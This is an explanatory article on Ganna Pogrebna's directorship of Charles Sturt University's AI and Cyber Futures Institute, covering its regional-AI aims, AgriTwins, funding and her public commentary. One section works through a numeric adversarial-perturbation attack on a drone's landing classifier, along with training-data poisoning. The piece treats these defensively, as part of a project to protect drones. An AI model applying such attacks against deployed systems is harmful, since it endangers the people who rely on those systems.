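# Ganna Pogrebna and the AI and Cyber Futures Institute at Charles Sturt University

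## The founding of the institute and its aims, 2022

The AI and Cyber Futures Institute (AICF) was a research institute at Charles Sturt University, in New South Wales, Australia, that worked on artificial intelligence, data science and cybersecurity. Ganna Pogrebna, an economist by training who became a behavioural data scientist, was its first director, from May 2022. The institute is now a centre with a different director. Its declared purpose was "regional discovery", meaning the development of AI from rural data and conditions so that it serves rural people and also society at large. (In Australian usage "regional" means outside the major cities, and covers country towns as well as farming areas.)

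Charles Sturt has been a university since 1989. According to its *Organisation Statement*, it is the largest regional university in Australia, with more than 33,000 students, and is strong in online teaching. Most of its campuses are in regional cities such as Bathurst, Dubbo, Orange and Wagga Wagga, but it also has one in Canberra and, since early 2024, one in North Sydney.

### Pogrebna's earlier work

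Pogrebna studied economics in Kansas City and Innsbruck, and held posts at Columbia, Bonn, Warwick, Birmingham and Sydney, among other universities. She also led work on behavioural data science at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI and data science centre. In *Cybersecurity and AI a new way forward for regional research and futures* (2022), Charles Sturt University's press release about her appointment, she said she began in decision theory, the study of how people choose when they are unsure of the results. She wrote mathematical models to predict human behaviour and tested them in the laboratory, but soon saw a need to study behaviour "in the wild", especially where people deal with technology. She reasoned that a system that recommends products or automates a task works only if its designers can predict what people prefer and where they want help.

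Pogrebna moved into behavioural data science, which combines behavioural science with data science to model and predict how people, algorithms and complex systems behave under risk and uncertainty. The papers listed on her Charles Sturt University staff profile cover subjects as different as the emotional arcs of Hollywood films (2021) and software that detects spear phishing, or fraudulent messages aimed at a particular person (2022).

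Her best-known contribution to cybersecurity is a questionnaire, the Cyber Domain-Specific Risk Taking scale, or CyberDoSpeRT. It adapts DOSPERT, which psychologists introduced in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*. DOSPERT assumes that risk taking varies by area of life; for example, a person who gambles may still wear a seatbelt. It covers five areas: financial, health and safety, recreational, ethical and social. In *The effect of personality on likelihood of contracting SARS-CoV-2*, which used a 30-item form, respondents rated each activity twice on a scale from 1 to 7, first for how risky it seemed and then for how likely they would be to do it.

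CyberDoSpeRT applies the same two measures, perceived risk and risk taking, to life online, across five dimensions of its own. According to the University of Birmingham's *Birmingham researcher receives British Academy of Management Award*, a team led by Pogrebna tested the scale on representative samples in the United States and the United Kingdom and sorted people into four types. "Relaxed" people take many risks and perceive little danger, and "anxious" people do the reverse. "Opportunistic" people perceive the danger but take many risks anyway, and "ignorant" people take few risks and perceive little danger. Americans took more risks overall, which the team attributed to a larger share of relaxed people in the United States and of anxious people in Britain.

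A person's type also correlated strongly with their ability to recognise cyber threats. The team therefore concluded that businesses should tailor their security warnings to each type, advice that the trade news outlet SecureWorld (2018) also reported. The correlation is useful because it links questionnaire answers to a practical ability, but it does not establish that tailored warnings work better. A trial that sent different warnings to different types would be the natural test.

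In *Personal Values and Cyber Risk-Taking*, Gandal, Weinstein and Roccas added six cyber items of their own to DOSPERT and found that these formed a cluster separate from the other five areas. This suggests that people have a distinct attitude to cyber risk, but does not establish whether it has five dimensions, as in Pogrebna's scale. Bogodistov, Stafyeyeva and colleagues later extended her scale in *AI-CyberDoSpeRT* to measure how aware managers are of AI-driven attacks.

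### The appointment and the three-institute plan

Charles Sturt University announced Pogrebna's appointment on 25 May 2022. The institute was then called the Cybersecurity and Data Science Institute and was only just being set up. Mark Evans, who ran research at the university, said he looked forward to working with her "to establish" it. The release called her both "Inaugural Academic Director" and "Executive Director" without explaining the difference. Five days later, a trade press article, *Charles Sturt appoints behavioural data science leader* (Bushell-Embling, 2022), used the academic title, but the executive title lasted. It appears in the university's *Artificial intelligence ‘Acceleration Fellows’ harness the power of interdisciplinary research*, which announced fellowships for 2023-24. That announcement also uses the name "Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Futures", so the university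 adopted the present name between late May 2022 and then.

Pogrebna said in May that her goal was to avoid "building a silo". She had spent several weeks visiting researchers across the campuses, and wanted the institute to build on local talent before adding partners in Australia and abroad. She promised to work closely with industry, and said the institute would consult First Nations (Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander) advisers and bring more women and members of minority groups into the field. She also spoke of methods to verify the integrity, accountability and resilience of digital systems, with applications including agriculture and health.

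Those two applications matched the university's other investments. Two months earlier, the university had opened the Gulbali Institute in Wagga Wagga, according to its *Charles Sturt launches research institute with focus on agriculture, water and environment* (2022). The name comes from a Wiradjuri phrase meaning "to understand country". The university had chosen three fields for strategic investment, each to have its own institute: agriculture, water and environment; regional health; and cyber security and data science.

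The fullest account of the plan is in Charles Sturt University's *Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Futures Research Institute Advisory Board*, the terms of reference for a board of outside advisers. The AI institute was to draw on the university's existing strengths in data mining, cybersecurity and AI, and to work where big data meets health, agriculture and rural life. This made it something of a service partner to the other two institutes as well as a research body in its own right. Money was part of the plan too. The university wanted "significant and sustained growth" in research and innovation income, and hoped to be more resilient and sustainable by the end of the decade. That may help to explain the choice of director, since the university credited Pogrebna with more than A$26 million in competitive research funding since 2013. (The figure does not separate projects she led from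 those she joined.)

The board has an external chair, the vice-chancellor or a nominee, and seven to ten other external members. The University Council appoints the chair on the advice of its Foresighting Committee, and the committee appoints the other external members, for up to two terms of three years each. The board meets at least twice a year. It advises on strategy, research links, funding sources, the practical use of results, and cooperation with the other institutes, and its members act as ambassadors. It reports to the Foresighting Committee, which reviews its performance every two years. The board's listed responsibilities do not include control over budgets, appointments or research projects.

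The institute has eight guiding principles. It is meant to be world-class and a national intellectual leader on rural, regional and remote issues, with a focus on the university's own regions and on rural and remote areas. Its research should address clearly defined challenges and lead to demonstrable improvements. Other principles cover originality, long-term foundations, collaboration, links with teaching, and ethical practice.

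The terms are more specific about First Nations people than Pogrebna's remark about advisers. Research must be ethical and appropriate to First Nations people, communities and organisations, with First Nations representation and suitable governance. The rule for the board is weaker. Its membership "should strive to achieve" First Nations representation, but no seat is reserved.

### Aims and objectives

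The university's current statement of aims is a later version that uses "centre" instead of "institute", so its wording may differ from what Pogrebna and her colleagues first wrote. In it, Charles Sturt University makes four commitments. It commits to building trustworthy data-driven systems and reporting openly on how all AI-related research is done. It also commits to designing AI that is inclusive, works with other systems, and is relevant to rural areas as well as cities. The third commitment is that AI designs should not exploit rural populations to benefit urban systems, and the fourth is that regions and cities should create things together on respectful terms.

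The university first presents these commitments as directions that rural data and tools "will suggest", and then as the means by which it will build a centre of excellence in regional New South Wales. The second version is more demanding because it makes the commitments duties of the centre, not just hoped-for results of its research.

Five objectives follow:

1. Advance research in data science, AI and cybersecurity with a regional character, including theory that is of use to society as a whole.
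2. Apply the research to real problems, together with practitioners, so that it leads to new businesses, services and jobs.
3. Train academics and practitioners who have both technical and ethical skills.
4. Make Charles Sturt a leader in AI and cybersecurity research for regional discovery.
5. Lead public discussion of AI for regional futures, and influence industry, government and regulation.

None of the institute's five objectives has a number or deadline attached, so it is hard to say what would count as missing one, although jobs, new businesses and trained graduates can at least be counted. The research programmes the institute went on to run are a better guide to what the objectives meant in practice.

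### The argument for regional AI

Behind the aims is an argument that the university states in a few sentences. Spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Most research in AI and data science happens in large cities.
2. Its tools therefore fit the data and conditions of large cities.
3. Rural people therefore gain less from it.
4. Tools that suit rural conditions would serve rural people better, could also serve everyone else, and would give Australia an advantage over other countries.

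A farm example with invented figures shows how this might work. Suppose a company sells ear tags and software that flag sick cattle. Its engineers train the software on herds in small paddocks near a city, where the phone signal is good. In a herd of 1,000 with ten sick animals, the software flags nine of the sick ones and 2 per cent of the healthy ones, about 20. The farmer checks 29 animals and finds nine that need a vet.

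On a large inland property, the signal drops out, so readings arrive hours late or not at all. The cattle also behave differently, walking a long way to water and lying still through the hot part of the day, which the software mistakes for illness. If it now flags 20 per cent of the healthy animals, the farmer has 207 to check across a huge area to find the same nine sick ones, and will probably stop using the tags. A satellite link would solve the signal problem, which is a lack of access. The false alarms are a problem of poor fit, and fixing them requires data from cattle on properties of that kind.

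The premise about cities, which Pogrebna also stated in May 2022, is plausible, but neither she nor the university offered figures for it. It also supports less than it appears to, because a team in Sydney can train a model on data from wheat paddocks. How well a tool fits depends more on where its data come from and how people will use it than on where the researchers work. Some AI already suits farms. *On the Road to Gundag(AI)* (Sheldrick, 2024) mentions Ceres Tag, which farmers use to monitor livestock, and SwarmFarm Robotics, whose machines reduce herbicide use.

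Charles Sturt University overstates its claim that rural people gain less from data-driven research. Citing the United Nations, it puts the world's rural population at 3.4 billion and describes these people as "currently unable to enjoy the benefits of data-driven research". Its reason is that city technologies are "not always" operational, effective or relevant in regional communities, but this does not show that people there are unable to benefit.

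The newest figures on internet use, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, allow a rough check of the claim. ITU (2026) estimated that 63 per cent of rural residents and 82 per cent of urban residents had access to the internet. At the rural rate, about 2.1 billion of 3.4 billion people would be online and 1.3 billion offline. The claim was also too strong in 2022, the founding year. ITU's *Internet use in rural areas is slowly catching up with urban areas* gives urban use that year as 82 per cent, 1.8 times the rural rate, which implies that about 46 per cent of rural people were online.

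The change since then is harder to interpret because the agency revises earlier estimates with each edition. ITU's *Little progress in bridging the urban-rural divide* (2024) put rural use at 48 per cent. The figure a year later was 58 per cent, but part of that increase is probably due to recalculation.

Farmers can also benefit from research without being online, for example by planting a better crop variety, and a fast connection does not guarantee that they will find anything worth using. But the 3.4 billion differ in their access to the internet. According to ITU's *The urban-rural divide remains wide in regions with low penetration* (2025), the urban rate of internet use was only 1.1 times the rural rate in high-income countries, which include Australia, while just 14 per cent of rural people in low-income countries were online. For most rural people in low-income countries, a model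 that fits Australian farm data better would change little until they had a connection.

Even in rich countries, people counted as internet users can have poor service. Sheldrick's team interviewed owners and operators of small and medium-sized rural businesses in Australia and northern Sweden, along with researchers, technology providers and lenders who deal with them. Connectivity was the most common barrier. Outages generally took hours to fix in cities but could take weeks in regional areas. Sheldrick thought the remedy was mostly money, since satellite links and better antennas already exist. Many of the businesses already used AI tools, sometimes without knowing it, and there was interest in using more, which is evidence against the idea that rural people are shut out of AI or uninterested in it.

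The same interviews contain some evidence of poor fit. Owners wanted to see a technology in action before they bought it, to be sure it would cope far from city services. But that is partly a worry about connections, and such interviews cannot show how often tools fail because their makers trained them on the wrong data. Access is therefore the better-documented problem, and it is mainly one for governments and telecommunications companies. An AI institute could do more about fit, but the university offered little evidence of the scale of that problem. Which problem matters more also depends on the tool. With a reliable connection, ChatGPT is the same program in Dubbo as in Sydney, whereas a cattle monitor needs training data from cattle like those it will monitor.

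Rural tools could fall short of the hope that they would serve everyone. If city tools work poorly in rural areas because conditions differ, rural tools might work poorly in cities and other rural areas for the same reason. The best reply is that some rural conditions are harder, so software that keeps working through a week without a signal will also work through a short outage in a city hospital. That argument applies to robustness but not to content. The cattle monitor's data on animals on inland properties is no use in a city, and possibly not much use on a dairy farm near the coast.

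This hope is also in some tension with the commitment not to exploit rural populations. A company that collects farm data to improve products for city customers would serve society at large, but it might also do what the university warns against. Much would depend on who owns the data and who shares in the revenue, and the published aims contain no rule on either.

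## Research programmes, grants and partnerships, 2022 to 2025

Pogrebna directed the institute as a whole, but other researchers led its programmes. Charles Sturt University's *Meet our team*, in a version from September 2025, names seven leads:

| Programme | Lead |
|---|---|
| Regional agricultural technology and environmental data science | Jian Liu |
| AI and digital health technology | Mohammad Ali Moni |
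| Smart and resilient supply chains | Ibrar Yaqoob |
| Cyber-physical systems, elsewhere called defence and cybersecurity | Fendy Santoso |
| Responsible AI | Immaculate Motsi-Omoijiade |
| Physics and machine learning | Ivan Maksymov |
| First Nations cultural innovation, with a focus on beauty and technology | Sasha Sarago |

The health programme came closest to the founding plan, in which the AICF was to support the university's two other institutes. It drew staff from both the AICF and the Rural Health Research Institute. According to Charles Sturt University's *AI and Digital Health Technology Program*, the projects included portable devices to diagnose heart attacks and depression, which could be useful in towns without specialists. Others, such as software to diagnose stroke from scans, would be equally useful in cities. The university described all the projects as under development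 and reported no clinical use.

Yaqoob's programme studied how shocks such as pandemics affect supply chains, and how to limit the damage. Maksymov's team worked on reservoir computing. In this method, a physical system, such as a set of waves, does part of a calculation, and the computer learns only a simple final step. This saves computing power, which the university considers scarce in regional areas.

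In October 2024 these two, along with Moni and the philosopher Morgan Luck, appeared on a list of the world's most cited 2 per cent of scientists, compiled by Stanford University and the publisher Elsevier. Charles Sturt University's *Among the world's leading researchers* (2024) presents the ranking as evidence of benefit to regional communities. But citations don't measure rural benefit, and some of the links the university draws are weak. For example, it connects a survey of security in "metaverse-empowered 6G wireless systems" with farm supply chains, and Luck's paper on why domination by a friendly super-AI "might not be so bad" with how to bring new technologies into society, especially in the regions, without worsening inequality.

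### AgriTwins

The farming programme's main project, AgriTwins, trains research students to build digital twins for agriculture. A digital twin is a computer model of a real object or system that takes in data from the original, so people can test decisions on the model before making them.

Charles Sturt University's *$1.59 million for AI and Cyber Futures Institute and Gulbali AgriPark* (2024) describes a project that CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, was to fund jointly with industry and the partner universities, for a total of A$1.59 million. The project had nine industry partners and four academic partners besides CSIRO. The money was for eleven research students: eight doctoral, two master's and one honours. (An honours degree in Australia is usually an extra research year after a bachelor's degree.) The university did not say how much of the total it would receive.

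Liu led the project. Pogrebna spoke for it in public, and the university later listed her as a supervisor of two student projects. CSIRO's *AgriTwins* lists Liu first among six chief investigators and does not include Pogrebna. It gives the four universities as Charles Sturt, Sydney, Queensland and New South Wales, so Charles Sturt seems to have counted itself among the four academic partners.

Most of the A$1.59 million budget was probably for students' living costs. The doctoral stipend was A$42,483 a year for three and a half years, according to Charles Sturt University's *AgriTwins Scholarship Prospectus*. Eight of these stipends come to about A$1.19 million. Adding two research master's stipends at the same yearly rate for two years each, and one honours stipend of A$10,000, brings the total to A$1.37 million, or 86 per cent of the budget. It is therefore fair to judge AgriTwins first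 on whether it trains people, and only then on whether their models are useful to farmers.

### How a digital twin of a farm works

The most ambitious student project was a digital twin of the university's commercial farm. The plan was to gather records of soil, weather, land use and farm management in one database and add live readings from soil moisture probes and robotic sensors. A crop model such as APSIM, which simulates plant growth, would then run separately for each small square of the map. Farm managers would use a dashboard of the results to decide how to manage crops and where to put crops, pasture and wildlife areas.

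Irrigation is a simple case. A twin can keep a running account of the water in the soil:

water tomorrow = water today + rain + irrigation − crop use − drainage

In an example with invented figures, a paddock holds 60 mm of water that the crop can use. The crop takes up 6 mm a day and suffers if less than 30 mm is left. Without rain or drainage, the farmer has five days before the water falls to that level. The next morning the model predicts 54 mm, but a hot wind has dried the ground and the probe reads 51 mm. The twin replaces its prediction with the reading and raises its estimate of daily use to 9 mm.

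Rain is due in three days, and the farmer wants to know whether to wait for it. The twin predicts that waiting will leave 24 mm when the rain arrives, which is too little, while irrigating with 15 mm today will leave 39 mm. A model without a probe would still have assumed 6 mm a day and predicted 36 mm after three more days, so the farmer would have waited and damaged the crop.

The probe helps only if it is in the right place. Soil texture, organic matter and compaction vary within a paddock, and people often position probes according to the shape of the land and how water runs off it, which can miss those differences. If the probe is in clay that stays moist, the twin's advice will be to wait while the sandy half of the paddock dries out. One honours project was to look for better probe positions.

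Crop models have a related weakness. According to Charles Sturt University's *Next Gen Graduate Program Projects*, people usually apply them at coarser scales, and a student was to test how well they matched differences between nearby probes on the university's Dhulura farm. If the match is poor, a map with a separate forecast for each square will look more precise than it is.

Other data have limits too. One existing system estimated soil carbon from satellite images and soil, weather and climate records. It correctly showed less carbon in dry periods and more in wet ones, but according to the prospectus, precise results are difficult to get from satellite data alone. Australia's wool forecasters relied on a five-yearly farm survey that the national statistics bureau had decided to end, and one doctoral project was to find a way to forecast without it.

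An attacker can do harm by changing only the data a twin relies on. In the irrigation example, if someone alters the probe's reading from 51 mm to 60, the twin predicts 42 mm after three days and recommends waiting, and the crop suffers. If the twin controls the irrigation itself, there may be no farmer in a position to notice. A broken probe can do the same damage, so it is worth comparing each probe with its neighbours and with recent rainfall even if nobody wants to attack the farm.

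Privacy is another concern, since a buyer who could see a farm's expected harvest might bargain harder. Charles Sturt University's *AICF Institute PhD Scholarships* lists research topics on both problems, including software that detects intruders in a farm's digital twin, and federated learning, in which several farms train a shared model while each keeps its own data.

None of the twelve projects in the AgriTwins prospectus has cybersecurity among its objectives, although the university advertised the programme as "cyber-secure" agriculture. The university also promised "quantum twins", but the term appears only in the dairy project, whose description involves ordinary satellite, drone and sensor data and no quantum method.

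### What AgriTwins had produced by 2026

Students were supposed to start by 28 March 2025, more than a year after the announcement, but recruitment took longer. Charles Sturt University's *AgriTwins Scholarships* gave May and June 2025 as the dates for notifying applicants, and AcademicJobs' *PhD Student Scholarships in Agriculture and AI* advertised four doctoral places with a closing date of 26 September. The partner universities were also recruiting, and the University of Sydney's *The CSIRO PhD Scholarship* invited applications for a project on rice until 24 November 2025. In November, Charles Sturt's project list still described some projects as "in design phase with industry".

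The rules may have made the places harder to fill. Applicants had to be Australian or New Zealand citizens or permanent residents of Australia, study full-time, and have or acquire a mix of programming and farming knowledge. Doctoral students also had to spend six months with an industry partner.

A doctoral student who started on time in March 2025 would finish around September 2028, so the lack of doctoral graduates by the end of 2026 is expected. An honours student could have finished by then, but the university's project lists and advertisements name no graduates and describe no farm that uses a twin from the programme. It is unclear how many of the eleven places the partners filled. The institute's team page lists eleven doctoral students, but it doesn't give their projects, and AgriTwins planned for only eight doctoral students.

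PaddyVision and a national digital twin of agriculture are related to AgriTwins but did not result from it. PaddyVision is an instrument that measures the quality of rice when a farmer delivers it, without destroying the grain. The rice company SunRice had already developed it, and the student's task was to develop it further, according to a later version of Charles Sturt University's *Next Gen Graduate Program Projects*. The Australasian Space Innovation Institute launched the other project, an A$15 million digital twin of all Australian agriculture, with Charles Sturt as a supporter, according to Spatial Source's *National Digital Twin for Australian Agriculture*.

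### Protecting drones from attacks on their AI

Santoso's programme had a share of a A$445,000 grant that the Australian Research Council, a government funding body, awarded in November 2023 for a project on protecting drones from adversarial machine-learning attacks. Santoso led Charles Sturt's part of the project, which was allocated about A$100,000, according to Critical Comms' *ARC research grant to safeguard UAV technologies* (2023). The University of Wollongong's *UOW-led project aims to protect drones from cyber attacks* confirms the total and names Willy Susilo, a Wollongong cryptographer, as the overall leader. The other partners were the University of Southern Queensland and two companies, Sky Shine Innovation and Hover UAV.

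An adversarial machine-learning attack is an attempt to make an AI system err by tampering with its inputs or its training data. Small changes to an input can be enough. In a simplified example with invented figures, a drone's software checks whether a landing spot is clear by multiplying the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.02 or −0.02 and adding up the results. A score above zero means "obstacle", and the image of a spot with a fence post on it scores 1.5.

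An attacker who knows the weights changes the brightness of every pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, always in the direction that lowers the score. Each change lowers it by only 0.0002, but 10,000 of them lower it by 2, to −0.5. The drone then classifies the spot as clear, although a person would see no difference in the picture. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.02. So a drone that works well in dust and poor light may still be easy to fool on purpose.

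Attackers can rarely edit what a drone's camera records, but they may be able to put a printed pattern where the camera will see it. They can also tamper with the training data, which is called poisoning, for example by adding pictures of power lines labelled "clear".

Defences also have drawbacks. One defence, regularisation, limits how strongly a model can respond to its training data. Imperial College London's *Adversarial Machine Learning* reports that too little regularisation leaves a model vulnerable to poisoning, while too much makes it less accurate when nobody is attacking. The right amount depends on how aggressive the attack is, so the Imperial researchers proposed methods that learn how much to apply. Speed also matters for a drone, because a defence that takes several seconds to check an image is too slow to help it avoid a tree.

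Santoso was to install the project's defences on real drones and measure how well they worked and whether they ran fast enough. The plan covered fixed-wing aircraft for remote areas and highways, and smaller quadcopters for cities. Santoso and Susilo argued that weak security was holding back the use of drones in deliveries, farming and bushfire response. The concern is plausible for regional Australia, though neither gave evidence of how often such attacks happen.

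Later figures for the grant are higher. Charles Sturt University's *Cyber secure, innovative and connected regional communities* gives A$464,509 for 2023 to 2027, and CivicGraph's *Robust Defences against Adversarial Machine Learning for UAV Systems* (2026), a grant database entry, gives up to A$497,588. Adjustment for inflation may explain the increases. Charles Sturt lists the whole sum beside Santoso's name and credits Santoso with securing the funding, which could lead readers to think the university received all of it, although its share was a little over a fifth on the original figures.

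That share would pay for roughly one doctoral student. Charles Sturt University's *ARC Linkage PhD Scholarship*, an undated advertisement still online in April 2026, offered A$35,000 a year for three years, or A$105,000, to a student who would work on the project with Santoso. CivicGraph lists the grant's end date as 30 September 2027, so a student who started in mid-2026 would still have well over a year of the scholarship left when the grant ended.

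### Fellowships and the Defence Innovation Network

The Acceleration Fellowships were the clearest result of Pogrebna's promise to avoid "a silo". They gave academics elsewhere in the university relief from teaching and money for a research project. Charles Sturt University named three fellows for 2023-24 but did not publish the amounts awarded. Arash Mahboubi studied the threat to farming from quantum computers, which could break much of the encryption now in use. Michael Bewong worked on ways to link records about the same person or thing without revealing private information. Luck, the philosopher on the citation list, asked whether a principle of reciprocity could set limits for the ethics of generative AI.

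Mahboubi and Bewong came from the computing school and Luck from the school of social work and arts, so the scheme reached beyond the institute's own staff and beyond computer science. The university announced another round, with fellows to start in 2025, but the institute's team page of September 2025 lists only the original three, so the scheme may not have lasted.

In December 2023 Charles Sturt joined the Defence Innovation Network, a group of universities that works with industry on research for the Australian military. The New South Wales government and the Defence Science and Technology Group, the defence department's research arm, support the network. Its other eight members included the Australian National University and the universities of Sydney and Wollongong. Charles Sturt University (2023) presented the institute as its main link to the network, and Pogrebna said she wanted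 to argue within the network for defence research in regional areas.

Membership gave the institute contacts and a chance to join projects, but the announcement included no grant. The university said the network had attracted more than 120 projects worth over A$120 million since 2017. These all predate Charles Sturt's membership, so they are not income for the institute.

The same caution applies to the A$26 million in research funding that the university credited to Pogrebna when it appointed her, because she had won or shared in it before the institute existed. The institute's own grants were small compared with that sum and with the university's research income. That income was A$44 million in 2024, against a target of A$51 million, according to the Australian Department of Education's *2025-2026 Mission-Based Compact Between the Commonwealth of Australia and Charles Sturt University*,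 which the university signed in November 2025. Even if Charles Sturt had received the whole AgriTwins budget in 2024, it would have made up less than 4 per cent of that income. In the compact, the university credits its investment in research, including the institutes, with "strong results" in winning grants, but gives no separate figure for the AICF.

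## Public statements and the change of director, 2023 to 2026

Pogrebna represented the institute in public while other researchers ran its programmes. From 2023 she spoke and wrote about subjects including rural communities, business strategy, nuclear weapons and women's distrust of AI. Most of this concerned how people and automated systems affect each other's decisions.

### Interviews and an award, 2023 and 2024

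In 2023, shortly before the Women in AI awards in Sydney, Pogrebna gave a video interview on the social effects of behavioural data science for Digital Nation's *Minicast*. Charles Sturt was a lead partner of the awards and Digital Nation was a media partner, so the interview also helped to promote the event.

A year later Pogrebna won the cybersecurity prize at the Asia-Pacific edition of the same awards. She dedicated it to First Nations people and people in rural and regional areas, and said she worked every day to ensure that AI was "giving back to your communities", according to Charles Sturt University's *International AI award for risk and cybersecurity* (2024). She was also glad that Women in AI, which campaigns to close the gender gap in the field, still paid attention to the regions. The university said the institute aimed to support regional and rural women working in AI, but mentioned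 no scheme or target.

The university and the institute sponsored a different prize that evening, for AI in agribusiness and rural development. It went to Nicole Robinson, co-founder of LYRO Robotics, which makes robots for the food supply chain.

In August 2024 Pogrebna joined a panel on how to govern AI in *Ok, Doomer! The NEVER podcast* (2024), a European Leadership Network episode about AI and existential risk. The other panellists were Konrad Seifert, of the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, and Nicolò Miotto, an arms control specialist. The panel discussed regulation, the role of the United Nations, and whether developers understand how others might misuse their technology. The network's summary does not attribute any particular view to Pogrebna.

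### Digital twins in business

Kenny and Pogrebna (2024) extended the idea of the digital twin from physical objects such as wind turbines to business processes and supply chains. Their article, *Digital Twins Can Help You Make Better Strategic Decisions*, appeared in the *Harvard Business Review* that September. Graham Kenny specialises in strategy and performance measurement.

In Charles Sturt University's *‘Digital twins’ transform business according to research in the Harvard Business Review* (2024), Pogrebna said that predicting the results of complex changes had been a "roll of the dice", but that managers now had an accurate and accessible way to do it. Even small firms could use generative AI to turn their customer records into detailed models of different customer groups, then test decisions on them.

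"Accurate" is a strong word, and the university's announcement gives no error rates. An example with invented figures shows one difficulty. A bakery sells 1,000 loaves a week at $6 and 960 at $6.50, and the owner is considering $8. A model that extends the trend predicts sales of 840 loaves and an increase in revenue from $6,000 to $6,720. But a nearby supermarket sells similar bread for $7.50, so at $8 many customers switch, sales fall to 600 loaves, and revenue drops to $4,800. The owner could not have predicted this from the bakery's records, because its price had never been above the supermarket's.

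Pogrebna later gave advice that partly meets this objection. In a November 2025 interview, she told managers never to rely entirely on simulation and to keep talking to real customers. She also described a media company that had planned its content by age group. Her team instead studied six months of customers' behaviour and found a large group of fantasy fans aged 20 to 50 whom the company had missed.

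The 2024 announcement also describes a larger farming project than AgriTwins, which the university had launched earlier that year. The institute now planned to recruit twelve doctoral students, four more than AgriTwins had funding for, to build fifteen agricultural twins. It was also in early talks about twins for defence and mining.

### A digital twin for nuclear decisions

The institute's most unusual use of the technology concerned decisions about nuclear weapons. *Technological complexity and risk reduction* (Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues, 2025) proposed that nuclear states use digital twins to study how a crisis might escalate, especially when AI, cyberattacks and deepfakes affect it together. Pogrebna's co-authors were Immaculate Motsi-Omoijiade, Nathan Damaj and Jake McNaughton from the institute, and Rishi Paul and Graham Stacey from the European Leadership Network, a group of past,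 present and future European leaders that works on security problems. The German foreign office funded the project.

Such a twin would model how leaders receive warnings, interpret them and choose a response. Users could replay a past incident, such as the Soviet false alarm of 1983, and change one factor at a time, for example the quality of the intelligence or a leader's prejudices about the enemy. Between October 2024 and February 2025 the two organisations tried an early prototype with experts on nuclear decisions and new technologies. They concluded from this that larger models could help expose weak points in command systems and strengthen human oversight where AI assists in decisions.

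Pogrebna and colleagues argued that ordinary statistical methods work poorly for nuclear risk because there have been so few crises to learn from. That is true, but the same shortage affects digital twins. Nobody can check a twin's forecast of nuclear escalation the way a farmer can check its forecast of soil moisture against a probe the next morning. Officials could still use a twin to find a danger they had not thought of, but it would be a poor basis for estimating how likely that danger was. The team accepted that twins cannot predict the future.

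They also warned that a nuclear state might use a twin to plan how to fight a war, which could make the use of nuclear weapons more likely and deepen its rivals' suspicions. Their main proposals were talks among the nuclear powers on using twins responsibly and transparently, and working groups that include states without nuclear weapons. It is unclear how far such cooperation could go, because a good twin would reveal weaknesses in a country's own command system that its government has strong reasons to keep secret.

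### AI and gender, July 2025

On 10 July 2025 Newsweek published "AI is creating a new gender divide". Wikipedia cites the article for Pogrebna's research on women's distrust of technology. According to Wikipedia's summary of the argument, misogyny in algorithms and bad early experiences with AI lead women to distrust it and stop using it, which widens the gender gap in adoption.

The gender gap in use has narrowed, at least in the United States. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February 2026 that 50 per cent of men and 47 per cent of women ever used AI chatbots. Two years earlier the figures were 39 and 28 per cent, although Pew then asked a slightly different question, and asked only people who had heard of chatbots. Fortune (2026) reported a similar change in OpenAI's own data, with the share of users with typically feminine names rising from 37 per cent in January 2024 to 52 per cent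 in July 2025, the month of the Newsweek article.

The part of the argument about distrust has more support. Pew found that women were more sceptical about AI and its effect on their own lives, and that men used chatbots more regularly and for a wider range of purposes. These findings do not show whether bad early experiences caused the scepticism. Women may also have reasons unrelated to their experiences with AI systems, such as fear for their jobs. They also remain a minority among the people who build AI, making up 30.5 per cent of AI professionals according to Stanford researchers cited by Fortune.

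### Who is better at spotting new attacks?

Pogrebna's fullest public discussion of cybersecurity in this period was an interview on the *Technology & Security Podcast with Dr Miah Hammond-Errey*. The podcast's episode list gives a release date of 4 November 2025, after Pogrebna had left the institute. The show notes give no recording date, so the interview may have been recorded before or after she left.

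Technology & Security's *Human behaviour, digital twins and resilient cybersecurity with Prof Ganna Pogrebna* treated security as a matter of human behaviour as well as software. One conclusion from the conversation was that incentives and performance targets are still among the best ways to change what people do. For example, if a company rewards its staff only for speed, they are likely to skip security checks. Another was that users should help design security tools, because this works better than getting people to adopt finished ones. Pogrebna also recommended "inclusion riders", contract clauses that require a project to involve members of under-represented groups.

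The most testable claim is that people still detect new kinds of attack better than algorithms do. There is good reason to expect this of software trained on past attacks, because a new attack may not resemble any of them, but an employee may notice that a message from the boss sounds wrong without having seen that particular fraud.

Other software looks for anything unusual, and whether a person or the software does better then depends on the part of the job. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 100,000 logins a day, and that five come from an intruder using a new method. The software flags all five, along with 0.5 per cent of the normal logins, or about 500. An analyst then has to find the five among 505. The analyst may well be better than the software at that last step, but could never have read all 100,000 logins.

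By 2026 AI had become very good at finding software flaws, a task related to detecting attacks. Smashing Security's *This AI company leaked its own code. It’s also built something terrifying* describes Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that can find flaws and chain them together faster than any human. Finding a flaw means searching a program for an exploitable weakness, which a researcher can confirm by exploiting it, whereas detecting an attack means noticing a break-in amid a great deal of ordinary activity.

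The usual argument for Pogrebna's claim is that AI can only recognise what it has seen before. Mythos weakens that argument but does not refute the claim, though I don't expect the human advantage to last long.

 

In RMIT University's *What Australia can learn from global conflict to safeguard against cyber threats* (2026), Matthew Warren discusses a joint warning from the cyber agencies of Australia and four allies that AI is making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. An analyst who needs an hour to recognise an attack can do little if it ends within minutes.

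However, new methods may matter less than this debate implies. In a February 2026 episode of Hammond-Errey's podcast, Min Livanidis, a security adviser at Microsoft, discussed how most successful attacks still exploit basic weaknesses. A direct test of Pogrebna's claim would give analysts and a current AI system the same records of an attack that was new to both, and count each one's misses and false alarms. None of the 2026 evidence above comes from such a test.

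### Bias, misplaced trust and control

A second podcast, *Ganna Pogrebna on behavioural data science, machine bias, digital twins* (Dawson, 2025), came out on 18 November 2025 and clearly dates from after her directorship. In it, Pogrebna recalls what she did "when I was an exec director", and the host, Ross Dawson, introduces her as a professor at Queen's University Belfast.

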